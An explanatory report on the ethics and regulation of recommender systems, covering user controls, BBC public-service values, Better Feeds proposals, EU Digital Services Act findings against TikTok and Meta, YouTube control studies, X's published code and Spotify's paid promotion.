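User controls work better when platforms offer them at the right time. Moehring and colleagues recommend offering them at sign-up and after major changes, as well as in the settings. They also recommend letting users adjust either single items or whole topics.

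Brown's more ambitious options include middleware, outside curation services that users could plug into their platform accounts. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has suggested, for example, that a group of universities could run a filter to vouch for reliable sources. Another option is a personal assistant built on a language model, which would learn what its user wants and fetch it without the user opening the platform. With either option, the company that profits from clicks would no longer decide how to weigh users' wishes against their clicks, though the new provider would have to decide instead.

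In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with several new controls. Sliders let users set how much each of five kinds of data should count, including search history, friends' activity and demographic details. Another setting let them favour recent behaviour over old habits. A coloured icon on each video showed which kind of data had contributed most, so someone who turned up a slider could check whether more icons of the matching colour appeared. A "data diary" recorded how actions such as skipping a video had changed later recommendations.

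The participants wanted active influence over personalisation, and the features helped them interpret what they saw. But the mock-up was designed to provoke discussion and had no working recommender, so the study can't show whether people would keep using the sliders after a month or like the resulting feeds.

Explanations make controls more precise. Brown argues that "users like you watched this" has no value unless the site specifies whether "like you" refers to behaviour, location or something else. When a user presses "not interested", the site could display, "We showed you this because you watched three videos about this player. Should we show fewer about him, or less football?" The designer would then know which topic the user meant instead of having to guess. Similar questions about unrequested suggestions would leave room for discoveries like Ellie House's.

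### The BBC and public service values

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, worked with the BBC on how public broadcasters could build their values into recommenders. Its *Ethics of recommendation systems MOU* (2021) set out the project's terms. For the resulting report, *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), researchers interviewed 11 BBC staff and representatives of six other European broadcasters. They found that these organisations aim to reach more varied audiences and be useful to everyone, whereas private firms try to maximise the time people spend on their products.

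The report makes nine recommendations but sets no numerical targets. It recommends that broadcasters define public service value for the digital age, research whether audiences want personalisation at all, and involve the public in design. It also calls for shared tools to evaluate recommenders on the measures public broadcasters care about, and for standard descriptions of programmes. Standard descriptions are essential because if one department tags a programme "celebrity" and another tags a similar one "lifestyle", nobody can measure whether gossip has become rarer.

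*Recommenders with values*, by members of the BBC's recommendations team, shows how engineers handle values that have no agreed measure. Data scientists choose an algorithm and look for its trade-offs. BBC staff then rate individual recommendations on a qualitative scale in an internal web tool and add comments. The recommender has to meet a benchmark for editorial acceptance. The team then applies rules that re-rank or remove items to avoid legal problems and harmful combinations, and adds automated tests to check that the rules still apply.

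The BBC therefore uses people to judge qualities it can't define exactly and software to check rules that it can define. This division is sensible, but the BBC has an advantage because it makes or commissions everything it recommends. Editors at a site with millions of uploads could rate only a sample. Engagement also still matters a lot at the BBC, because its data scientists begin by looking for algorithms likely to increase it without compromising other aims. Iordache et al. (2025) interviewed 16 representatives of public service media about the BBC and the Flemish broadcaster VRT, and describe the same balance between market pressure and public mission.

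Outsiders can't easily check the result. Bolton's *Public service streaming platforms should promote public service content* discusses a report which found that British public broadcasters are not open about how their streaming services recommend programmes.

### Better Feeds

The Knight-Georgetown Institute brought together 16 experts from universities, industry and civil society to write *Better Feeds*, which gives engineers more specific instructions. A platform should offer at least one feed that serves users' long-term value, meaning what they want when they think ahead, and make such a feed the default for minors. It must also honour what people say they want to see or block.

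Moehring and colleagues treat a user's explicit choices as the best evidence of long-term value. When those are missing, they suggest using the accounts the user follows, surveys, or predictions based on other people's survey answers. In effect, they adopt the norm that what users say they want should count for more than what they click on.

They also want platforms to publish the weights in their value models. Raw weights can mislead because they depend on the units, so platforms should first multiply each weight $w_k$ by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of its signal. If a share has a weight of 10 and the predicted chance of a share has a standard deviation of 0.03, the adjusted weight is 0.3. If viewing time has a weight of 4 per minute and a standard deviation of half a minute, its adjusted weight is 2.0, so it matters far more than sharing despite its lower raw weight. Measuring time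 in seconds would cut the raw weight to 0.067 but leave the adjusted weight at 2.0.

To protect trade secrets, platforms would publish only which quarter of the list each adjusted weight falls into. That would hide some large changes. For example, X's cut to the weight of a reply would not show up if replies stayed in the top quarter.

The most demanding proposal is a permanent programme of long-term holdout experiments. Each year, the platform would freeze the design for a random group of users for at least 12 months, except for urgent safety changes, and compare them with everyone else. It would track how many people still use the service after one, six and twelve months, what they say about it in surveys, and measures such as well-being or conflict. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check that the platform hadn't neglected the frozen version to make the new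 one look good.

A working "not interested" button may reduce viewing at first, so it could look like a failure in a two-week trial. A year-long trial might show that people who can remove gossip from their feeds stay longer and are happier. But the trial compares last year's feed with this year's, so if both pull people's tastes in the same direction, the results will be the same in both groups.

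Holdouts are also hard for small services. Suppose 70% of users normally stay for a year, and the platform wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in that rate at the usual 5% significance level. A very large platform would need to freeze about 16,500 users. A service with fewer than about 66,000 users couldn't reach that 80% chance even by freezing half of them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that year-long holdouts are uncommon even among platforms that run thousands of short tests.

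| | Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC | *Better Feeds* |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Public service value | Users' long-term value |
| What to measure | Editorial acceptance, reach across audiences, broadcasters' own measures of value | Retention, survey answers, well-being and harm over at least 12 months |
| Who judges | Editors, with more public involvement | Users, with an independent auditor |
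| A "not interested" press | One control among several to experiment with | A preference that the platform must honour |
| Main weakness | No agreed measure of success | Little to say about culture or providers |

Moehring and colleagues would also make platforms publish the targets they use to judge their product teams. This requirement may matter more than any ranking rule. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that companies often tie staff targets and rewards closely to engagement, so a team that builds an effective "not interested" button could miss its own target.

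### How fairness work happens at large companies

*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) is based on 2022 interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviews were about fairness, but an engineer asked to protect users' control would probably meet many of the same obstacles.

Fairness comes up at three stages of the work. While engineers gather data, the legal team tells them which personal details they may not use, and the engineers form their own hunches about what might be unfair. Before launch, they look for unexpected results, though they can't be sure how real users will behave. Specialist fairness teams usually get involved only once the system is in live tests. Most of the engineers can then decide whether to act on the specialists' advice. One said his team would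 normally remove a single data feature if asked, but anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion.

All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, and most were neutral about spending more, because managers prioritized other measures. They typically wrote more than five new fairness measures for each project. Half had trouble reusing old ones because nobody had documented them properly. Several faced thousands of user groups and couldn't check them all, and one complained that there was no convincing standard procedure for trading one group's interests against another's.

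The engineers worked much better with lawyers than with fairness specialists. The lawyers got involved early and gave clear answers with reasons, while the specialists sometimes used unfamiliar terms or commented on outdated designs. This suggests that engineers are more likely to act on a requirement with a number and a deadline than on a general appeal to fairness. However, Yan and colleagues caution that fairness may never fit rules as rigid as those for handling data.

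The sample is small, and people who agree to discuss fairness probably care about it more than most. Yan and colleagues didn't interview the lawyers or the specialists, who might describe the same meetings differently. The interviews also predate enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which may have given legal teams more to say about ranking.

### Can principles secure ethical practice?

*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that AI ethics borrowed its principles from medical ethics without the institutions that make them work. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a long professional history of working out what that requires. They also have proven methods for applying principles to cases, and can lose their licence for serious misconduct. AI developers have none of these to the same degree, and they owe their loyalty mainly to an employer.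 Companies can therefore all endorse "fairness" while disagreeing about what it requires.

One reply is that better methods can fill much of the gap. Yan and colleagues point to "Ethics as a Service", in which Jessica Morley and others propose giving organisations and engineers distinct roles in adopting principles and working out how to apply them. The release test for "not interested" is one such method, because engineers who disagree about autonomy can still agree on whether gossip fell by half.

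But Mittelstadt's point about accountability still holds despite this reply. A company can write an excellent test, fail it and launch anyway. The interviews suggest a partial answer, because the engineers treated a lawyer's "no" as final. A company could give a release test the same authority by barring any launch that fails it, and a regulator could require an outside audit of the results. Mittelstadt himself wanted to keep principles. He suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations than to that of individual engineers.

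### Who decides when requirements conflict?

Suppose a public broadcaster adopts two requirements for the week before an election. Pressing "not interested" must cut a topic's share by at least half, and every user must see at least four election reports in 200 items. If a user who would otherwise see 20 reports presses the button on election news, the broadcaster can meet both requirements by showing between four and ten. If the user would otherwise see only six, the first requirement allows at most three, so the broadcaster has to break one of the two.

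Van de Poel describes four strategies for such conflicts. The broadcaster could score both aims on one scale and choose the option with the highest total, which means deciding how much an election report is worth to someone who doesn't want it. It could set minimum standards for each aim, as it has here, but that failed for the second user. It could reinterpret a value, for instance by letting the button control personalised items but not the front page that editors choose for everyone. Or it could invent something new, such as a two-minute election summary outside the feed.

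When people disagree about the values themselves, van de Poel recommends including features that nearly everyone wants and avoiding those that some strongly oppose. People may also agree on a requirement for different reasons. An editor might accept the summary because it informs voters, and a product manager because it keeps the feed pleasant. Van de Poel warns against relying on negotiation alone, because the result may favor the most powerful participants and neglect people with little influence.

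At the BBC, editors, data scientists and product managers make these choices together, under a charter and editorial guidelines that none of them can set aside. At the companies in Yan and colleagues' study, the engineers who owned the recommender often made them with little guidance, while managers tracked other metrics. In practice, whoever can delay a launch makes the final decision, and the fairness teams in the study generally didn't have that power.

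A company can improve on this by setting the order of priority before it sees any test results, when nobody knows which team will lose. Legal duties come first, since no manager may waive them. For the rest, the company could name one person or panel outside the product team that can stop a launch and must publish its reasons. Users and providers should have seats on the panel, because they bear the consequences and the company's staff can't be relied on to speak for them.

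## How do the platforms' practices measure up?

Large platforms already do some of what the guidelines recommend. TikTok tries to space out repetitive videos, YouTube has a "not interested" button, and X has published its ranking weights. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these measures work, because the companies hold most of the data. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, has preliminarily concluded that several of TikTok's and Meta's measures don't work, but the companies can still contest those findings.

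### Ways of checking a recommender

Outsiders have six main ways to check what a recommender does.

| Method | Who pays | Who controls it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | The platform | The platform | Which risks the company recognises and how it responds | Whatever the company leaves out |
| Yearly audit | The platform | An outside firm that the platform hires | Whether the company followed the law's procedures | Effects that nobody measured |
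| Researchers' data access | Usually universities or funders | The platform holds the data, and regulators approve requests for internal data | Patterns across millions of users | Anything the platform didn't record |
| Test accounts | Whoever runs them | Whoever runs them | How a feed responds to a fixed pattern of behaviour | How real people behave |
| Donated data | Researchers | Researchers and volunteers | What real people saw | People who don't volunteer |
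| Published code | The platform | The platform | The steps in the ranking, and sometimes the weights | The data, and the effect on users |

Readers have reason to be sceptical of the risk reports, since a company has to explain how its product harms people while it earns its money from their engagement. Slaughter and May, a law firm that advises businesses, says the scheme therefore relies on "self-incrimination", though it means this as a complaint on the platforms' behalf. The public also sees the reports late. Google released its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* in December 2025 and noted that even this was earlier than the law required.

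Auditors are more independent, although the platform chooses and pays them. According to the accounting firm KPMG, 17 online platforms and two search engines had to be audited for 2023–24, and six more platforms for the following year. Two of those six, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit report by December 2025.

Readers of the platforms' risk reports disagree about them. The first EU-wide overview of the risks concluded that platforms' measures were proving effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. But *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, examined the second round of reports, which appeared in November 2025, and found no substantive change in how platforms deal with risks to elections and public debate.

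Regulators and courts can learn more than researchers can with any of these six methods, because they can force a company to hand over internal documents. Most of the detailed evidence on TikTok and Meta has come out this way.

### TikTok and addictive design

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, objecting to its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought that users could dismiss the screen-time tools too easily and that parental controls required too much time and skill from parents.

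The investigators read TikTok's risk reports and internal data, reviewed the scientific literature and interviewed experts on addiction. An EU official told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the investigators had found serious shortcomings in several of the risk reports. In a statement to Stokel-Walker for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

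### TikTok and rabbit holes

The second case concerns the ranking itself. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published a preliminary finding about rabbit holes, which are runs of increasingly similar recommendations on one theme. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how TikTok's main feed recommends more of one type of video after users interact with it. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

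In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), officials said they had examined roughly 20,000 videos with advice from mental-health professionals and system-design specialists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". One such video may be harmless, but an official said a chain of hundreds or thousands damages people's mental well-being. The officials believed this was the first time any regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

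The Commission found TikTok's three existing remedies inadequate. Martin reports that, according to officials, TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed were ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and "not interested" stopped working after a while. The press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), attributes the last problem to an algorithm that gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something.

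A simple value model with invented numbers shows how that could happen; TikTok's real weights are secret. Suppose each expected minute of viewing adds 4 points to a video's score, and pressing "not interested" takes 1 point from every video on that topic. If a user has pressed it for diet videos, a new one that they are expected to watch for half a minute scores 2 − 1 = 1. It still ranks above a cookery video with an expected twelve seconds of viewing, which scores 0.8. If the user then lingers on the diet video, the expected viewing time for the next one rises, and the 1-point penalty has even less effect.

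The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said it had a strong record of protecting users and giving them direct control.

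Outsiders can't yet judge who is right. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and TikTok's public statement contains no figures. Evidence that a feed repeats diet videos also doesn't show how many viewers it has made ill, although platforms must by law deal with risks as well as proven harm.

Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) offers some independent support, citing the organisation's repeated findings of rabbit holes on TikTok, most recently in France in October 2025. In that study, researchers set up three accounts registered to 13-year-olds and watched the sad videos that came up. Within about 20 minutes, almost everything in the three feeds concerned mental health. The study shows that a feed can narrow quickly, but it does not show how often this happens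 to real teenagers, because it used only three accounts and researchers chose what to watch.

It is also uncertain how well the Commission's remedy would work. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would lose its main source of information about people who never like or comment. The remaining signals, such as likes, can also lead users into rabbit holes. Following users' stated wishes wouldn't protect the user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. A limit on repetition would protect her better, so it is important to know what limit TikTok uses.

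### TikTok's 2025 risk report

The Commission acknowledges that TikTok identified some of these problems in its risk reports. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 report in detail. TikTok calls the problem "Concentrated Content" and accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may affect their well-being even when every video follows the rules.

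TikTok places Concentrated Content in a class called "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges. It gives the whole class one set of ratings. TikTok rates severity as medium-high and harm as likely, so the risk before safeguards is medium-high. After safeguards, it rates the risk as medium.

A single rating can conceal a safeguard that fails. If screen-time tools had cut the risk from extended use to low while the risk from rabbit holes stayed high, "medium" would be a fair summary but would hide the risk that needed attention. Isola adds that TikTok gives little information about what its feed serves after someone's first video on a theme, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme. Readers therefore can't reconstruct how the company arrived at its ratings. She also notes that TikTok attributes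 the risk to adults partly to how "some Adult Users use the Platform", although the law requires the company to assess the influence of the recommender's design.

TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, in which software avoids recommending a series of similar videos on themes that the rules permit but may cause problems in quantity. These include borderline extreme dieting and personal accounts of mental illness. TikTok says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", and doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. The limit matters because a rule against two diet videos in a row would still allow 100 in every 200, while a limit of one in twenty would allow 10.

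TikTok cites videos it removed as evidence for the medium rating. Between July 2024 and March 2025 it took down 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm after users reported them, and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities. But dispersion acts on videos that TikTok allows. Suppose a fifteen-year-old watches 200 videos one evening, and 60 of them are permitted videos about dieting. Even if TikTok removed every video that breaks its rules, the teenager would still see all 60.

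The evidence for the user tools has a different fault, because TikTok counts the people who use them but doesn't measure what happens afterwards. By March 2025, 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out a hashtag or keyword. That is roughly 1.5% of TikTok's monthly users there, who numbered about 170 million in the first half of 2025, based on the figures in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The low share fits the general finding that few people use recommender controls. Finding out whether those who used the filter then saw fewer unwanted videos would take a comparison like the release test for a "not interested" button.

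TikTok has had the means to make such a comparison. According to an internal review obtained by Bloomberg and described by Martin, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him.

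The case shows a difficulty with long-term holdout experiments. TikTok needed a control group to learn whether dispersion worked, but medical researchers ask patients for consent and stop a trial early if one group is clearly suffering. *Better Feeds* exempts urgent safety changes from its proposed holdouts, and that exemption should surely cover a feature designed to protect people from repeated videos about suicide.

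### What TikTok measured internally

*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the European risk reports with documents from American lawsuits, where plaintiffs have obtained internal company records. It finds that the reports mostly describe safeguards, while the companies' records contain detailed measurements of how young people use the apps.

An internal TikTok study found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. In the Commission's view, TikTok disregarded this kind of night-time use when it assessed the risks. In another document, TikTok staff described compulsive use as "rampant".

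In the documents, TikTok's head of research and development also reportedly wrote that the company could "accept a 5% drop in stay time" for groups such as minors and excessive users. Staff treated this figure as a limit for new features and tracked the screen-time tools to make sure they stayed within it. The 10% of 13- to 17-year-olds who used TikTok most spent more than 242 minutes a day on it. A 5% cut from 242 minutes would be about 12 minutes, leaving 230.

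A tool that worked very well would have failed this test. The test is an example of the problem the Knight-Georgetown Institute found with staff targets tied to engagement. One employee pointed out that the affected users also saw ads, so the tools might reduce revenue.

These documents are limited as evidence because plaintiffs chose most of what is public, many of the statistics are undated, and some predate TikTok's newer safety features. The defendants say they haven't yet had a full opportunity to present other evidence or interpretations. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. According to one expert's report, 10 million users exceeded six hours a day, a level that TikTok labelled "objective harmful usage" and placed at the 99th percentile. Chapman and Steinberg presume that these users were American minors. But if 10 million people are the top 1%, the whole group is a billion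 people, so the figure may cover users of all ages worldwide.

The lawsuits have also revealed more about time limits and notifications than about recommendations. Chapman and Steinberg say that the released documents so far offer no significant insight into TikTok's recommender, so the documents can't settle the dispute over rabbit holes.

### Instagram and Facebook

On 10 July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta that closely resemble the February case against TikTok. According to Slaughter and May's summary, the Commission thinks Meta disregarded information about how long minors use Instagram and Facebook at night, and about how its short-video and "stories" formats could lead to compulsive use. It found that teenagers could easily dismiss time limits, even those Meta switches on by default, and thought that tips and links on a separate safety page did too little.

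The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommenders "less engagement-oriented". Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any decision.

Because the Digital Services Act never mentions addictive design, Slaughter and May questions whether the Commission can force a company to redesign its product on such a vague basis. The firm also objects that a redesign might hurt small businesses that find customers through Instagram, and that the Commission was using the act against features it planned to regulate through a separate law.

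The objection about vagueness is the most persuasive. An engineer told to make a feed "less engagement-oriented" doesn't know whether to cut the weight given to comments by a tenth or to zero. The Commission was more specific with TikTok in November, when it named viewing time. But the missing phrase makes little difference, because platforms must reduce systemic risks whatever feature causes them.

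Meta's internal forecasts support the Commission's doubts about voluntary tools. In documents that Chapman and Steinberg cite, Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an opt-in reminder to take a break.

Meta's risk reports have drawn similar criticism to TikTok's. Meta sorts risks into 22 "problem areas" that match its internal teams, which makes it hard to see how a particular design might cause a particular harm. Liberties and EPD found that the company's first reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two platforms have different users and content. They also found that Meta focused more on users who break its rules than on harm from the platform itself.

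A more recent case suggests that a company can report the same risk year after year without reducing it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, states that the risk from scam advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram. This case concerns advertisements, not the ranking of ordinary posts.

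### Preliminary findings and final decisions

After the Commission issues a preliminary finding, it must let the company see the evidence and reply, and must consult a board of national regulators, before it can decide that the company broke the law. The Commission can also close a case by accepting binding commitments, as it did in a case about TikTok's public archive of advertisements (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). It is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

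| Company | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
| TikTok | Advertising archive | Closed with binding commitments, December 2025 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
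| Meta | Keeping out children under 13 | Preliminary findings, April 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary findings, December 2026 |
| Meta | Rabbit holes | Investigation open |
| X | Blue ticks, advertising archive, researchers' access | Final decision and €120 million fine, December 2025 |

None of the cases about how a feed ranks posts has reached a final decision. The decision against X concerned other matters, including researchers' access to data, which affects how well anyone can check its feed.

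### Do user controls change recommendations?

The best-known test is a Mozilla study of YouTube, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky. It used donated data from 22,722 people who installed a browser extension that put a "stop recommending" button on YouTube's videos. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four signals or, in a control group, nothing. The researchers then used software to estimate how many later recommendations resembled the videos people had rejected.

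Compared with the control group, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29%, disliking a video prevented 12%, and "not interested" prevented only 11%.

YouTube objected that its controls aren't supposed to block whole topics, since that could create echo chambers. The objection is partly fair, because someone who rejects a video about a footballer's divorce may still want football, and Mozilla's software might count further football videos as a failure. But YouTube chose to interpret rejections narrowly without asking users what they meant.

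A later study, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024) by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, got a very different result. It used automated test accounts, each of which watched many videos on one topic until YouTube recommended more of them, then tried one method of removing those recommendations. Pressing "not interested" worked best and removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. The methods had little effect on the suggestions beside a video that was playing.

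YouTube may have improved the button between the two studies, but their methods could also explain much of the difference in results. The test accounts did little but press the same button repeatedly. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as usual, and may have kept watching videos like the ones they rejected. So the button may work when an automated account presses it repeatedly, but do little for someone who presses it once and then gives in to curiosity, which would match the Commission's account of TikTok.

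The 2024 study also included a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% of whom didn't know that the "not interested" button existed. Most of those who knew about it had used it, and they rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5 on average. Poor design, rather than indifference, may therefore explain some of the low use of controls.

For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a group including the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar tested 47 Instagram safety tools for teenagers, covering messaging and privacy as well as recommendations. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available and that only eight worked as advertised. Meta replied that the report misrepresented how the tools work and how families use them. Several of the organisations involved in the report campaign for stricter regulation.

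### What X's code shows and hides

X is more open about its ranking than TikTok or Meta. Anyone can read the order in which its software filters and scores posts, and outsiders could see that replies lost most of their weight in the ranking between 2023 and August 2026. No risk report on TikTok or Facebook contains anything comparable.

Publishing code can also embarrass a company into changing it. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, readers found labels that recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or the company's owner, Elon Musk. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and soon removed them.

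But the most important finding about X's feed couldn't have come from reading the code. Gauthier and colleagues assigned people to different feeds, examined what they saw, and found that X's feed promoted conservative activists. A model that predicts engagement can learn to favour one side from users' past behaviour, without anyone writing an instruction to do so. The published files don't include data on that behaviour.

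Readers also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. That code omits the switch for Grok's label on reply-fishing posts, which leaves the rule's status uncertain. People can inspect X's formula, but checking its results would require data from the live system, and the Commission found in December 2025 that X had obstructed researchers who sought even its public data.

### Spotify and paid promotion

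Music services have attracted much less regulatory attention. Spotify was not among the 23 platforms that the EU placed under its strictest rules in 2023 and 2024, so it did not have to publish a risk report in those years. Its Discovery Mode feature raises a question of fairness between musicians.

An artist or label can mark songs as a priority, and Spotify then makes them more likely to appear in settings such as its personalised radio and autoplay. Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from streams in those settings rather than charging a fee in advance.

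Suppose a singer earns €30 from 10,000 such streams. In Discovery Mode the same streams earn her €21, so she needs about 14,300 streams to earn the same €30. If she is one of few artists to join, she may get far more streams than that. If every artist joins, none of them gains an advantage, and they all earn 30% less. Members of the US Congress warned of this kind of race to the bottom in a letter to Spotify in 2021.

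Spotify argues that artists with no marketing budget can use the feature, and that its software still takes into account whether a listener is likely to enjoy the song. Both points have some merit, and an upfront fee would favour rich labels more. But a song's ranking now depends partly on what its owner will give up, which none of the fairness rules based on relevance or equal exposure would allow.

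Listeners also have trouble finding out which songs are promoted, because Spotify discloses that commercial considerations may influence recommendations but has not labelled the individual songs. The listeners who told Holm and Sørensen that they suspected paid promotion were nearly right, and the label they asked for would be simple to add.

### Practice compared with principle

| Principle | What platforms do | What the evidence shows | What is unknown |
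|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on preferences | TikTok spaces out some sensitive themes and acknowledges that recommendations may narrow what people see | The Commission's preliminary view is that repetition continues | Whether users' tastes change over years, and whether they endorse the change |
| Fairness | Companies employ fairness specialists; Spotify trades exposure for lower royalties | Engineers can often ignore the specialists' advice | How exposure and accuracy differ between groups on most platforms |
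| Inclusivity and cultural diversity | TikTok and Meta assess risks to minors | None of the four main risk categories in TikTok's 2025 report is devoted to cultural diversity | Whether users or creators have changed any ranking decision; how often feeds recommend minority-language work |
| Transparency | Large platforms publish risk reports and audits; X publishes code | The reports rarely measure whether safeguards work | TikTok's and Meta's weights; TikTok's limit on repetition |
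| Control | Platforms offer buttons, filters and time limits | Few people use most of them; tests of "not interested" on YouTube range from 11% to 88% | How much each control changes the feeds of ordinary users over months |

The table contains more criticism of control and repetition than of fairness or culture, mainly because regulators have focused on the first two. The Commission's cases about feeds began with concerns about children and mental health. No regulator has demanded that TikTok show how often it recommends songs in Galician to people who would like them, or that Spotify publish women's share of first-place recommendations. Both companies could probably calculate these figures from records they already keep.
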